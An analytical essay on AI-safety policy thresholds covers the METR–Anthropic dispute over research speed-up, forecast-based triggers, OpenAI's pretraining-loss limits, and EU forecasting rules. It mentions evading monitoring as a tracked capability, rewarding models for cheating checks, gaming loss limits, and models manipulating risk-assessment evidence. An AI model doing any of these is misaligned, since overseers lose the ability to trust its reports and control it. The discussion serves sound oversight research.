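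METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such judgements. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Earlier research had also shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's own trial, for example, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

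METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have rejected that conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The second kind of evidence takes months to accumulate, so a developer can't use it when deciding whether to release a model. METR asked Anthropic for evidence that would show changes earlier.

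The dispute over the August report was about a much smaller gap. Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up of less than two, while METR calculated 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

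No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On Anthropic's capability index, the old pace was about 15 points a year, so the threshold of double that pace is about 30, and METR's main fit gives 29. Two trends that differ by one point a year take 4.5 years to move 4.5 points apart, which is the margin Epoch AI allows for a single new model on its own index. A rule with a sharp threshold therefore needs to specify what happens when the estimate is close to it.

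### The November determination

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three successive filings for Anthropic's planned share sale, across which the company changed its public position. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

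A day earlier, in documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This is compatible with the later statement, which is about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had concluded on November 6 that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

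Anthropic gave a good reason for using expectations: much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend steepens, the research behind the new models is already finished. If progress has doubled in speed, each month spent waiting for proof uses up twice as large a share of the time available for building safeguards.

This approach is weak because nobody outside the developer can check the forecast. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not publish them. The policy also does not define "expect" with a probability or time limit. If acting late is far worse than acting early, a developer that waits until the probability of crossing the threshold exceeds 50% will act too late.

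Forecasts of this speed-up have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and the AI Futures Project had expected less than METR found. A rule that relied only on these forecasts would not have taken effect in time. "Observe or expect" is a better rule because either an observation or a forecast is enough to trigger it.

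Whether a forecast should be enough also depends on what the rule requires. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers models past the threshold and leaves out important information. It does not have to stop training, but it promises to delay as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The policy's stronger recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own.

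These measures would do little harm if they were premature, so a forecast is a good enough reason to adopt them. A premature long pause would do more harm, so a developer could reasonably require a higher probability of danger before agreeing to one. But a forecast that danger is years away should not excuse a developer from testing, because forecasters failed to foresee both the 2024 trend break and the hacking results of April 2026.

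Anthropic could publish its expectation as a forecast that readers can later compare with the result, without revealing its methods. For example, it could state "a 70% chance that our best model's index score rises by at least 30 points in the next year" and give its reasoning to an outside reviewer.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

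Loss has advantages for this purpose. It saturates more slowly than benchmarks, and it also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. Developers can predict loss before a large training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could know in advance that a planned model would cross a limit.

Someone still has to forecast how soon developers would reach a limit. Suppose the limit is a loss 0.05 below that of today's best model. Developers would reach it in about four months at OpenAI's pace since February 2026, but would need more than two years at the pace before February. If the recent speed-up came from a backlog and loss goes back to falling by about 0.045 a year, they would reach it in 13 months. The same limit could therefore restrict developers within months or have no effect for years.

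The limit also needs to be tied to dangerous abilities. Nobody knows in advance which abilities appear at which loss, so a model could reach the limit after it gains a dangerous ability or long before. Pachocki acknowledged four problems: comparing developers, the lack of a connection to practical tests, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown lowest possible loss.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but named three drawbacks. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it through their choice of training recipe and test format, and a limit on it would push work towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The figures for OpenAI's models are more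 striking:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains how a developer could game such a limit. A model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing it, yet could be extremely capable. A developer could also do this less obviously, by training a model to give one token in every hundred a probability e^10, or about 22,000, times too low. This would raise its average loss by 0.10, enough to hide nearly eight months of progress at the recent pace. Auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps retrain the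 model to bring out its hidden capabilities.

Shifting work to reinforcement learning is harder to prevent, because it breaks no rule. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the limit. Reinforcement learning also has its own dangers, such as developers accidentally rewarding a model for cheating on a check.

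Researchers could also keep finding better algorithms while a limit was in force, and a developer that later broke or relaxed it could apply them all at once. Loss would stay flat and then drop steeply, as in gw's account of OpenAI's backlog. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict algorithmic progress as well. They still support the loss limit as it stands if a reasonable third party administers it, because even a temporary delay provides time and developers could improve the standard later.

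Anthropic proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is, but they have the same problems as capability tests, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows how hard the research speedup is to estimate. The proposals can be combined, since Pachocki's limits would also use other measurements and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Developers could use loss to get a warning before a training run, and capability tests to catch what reinforcement learning adds. A warning from either should stand even if the other shows no problem.

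### Forecasts in European rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explicitly calls for forecasts. Developers that sign its safety chapter define risk levels for their most advanced models, then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys or other developers' forecasts, but they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

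Signatories must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for growth in ability after the assessment, for tests that fail to get a model's best performance, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. These correspond closely to the terms in the margin formula. But the Code sets no formula or minimum accuracy, and signing it is voluntary. Developers send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which could compare old estimates with the dates when models reached each level.

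The EU's AI Act imposes a narrower legal duty, which requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. A forecast can also trigger this duty, but the rule is easy to apply because developers plan the compute for a training run in advance. They have much less control over when a model will acquire a dangerous ability.

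### When tests no longer give an upper bound

All these rules are harder to apply when a test can show only that a model is above some level, as was the case with METR's June tests of Claude Mythos 5.

A developer can treat a threshold as crossed once it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse, although it had not established that the model needed them. This is a sensible default for safeguards that do little harm if they are unnecessary.

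The developer can also extrapolate a rough upper bound from the last test that gave one. Suppose a test nine months ago showed that a model's horizon was at most 20 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months, the ordinary trend, raises that bound to about 113 hours, and doubling every 1.8 months raises it to 640. If the dangerous level is 160 hours, the developer can say that the ordinary trend has not reached it, but can't say that the model is safely below it.

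After that, the case for safety has to rest on something other than the models' inability. Anthropic's policy describes this change for sabotage by AI systems, where the argument may at first rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would need to restrict models' access, review their code, monitor their behaviour and show that they lack a tendency to deceive. The policy also warns that once AI has automated much of research, models may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

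If neither the tests nor the safeguards support a strong argument, the developer can limit access to the model or delay a larger one while evaluators build harder tests. Evaluators need to start building them early. If the ability doubles every 3.6 months, a test with room for two more doublings lasts about seven months. If a replacement takes a year to build, evaluators have to start while the current test has room for more than three doublings.
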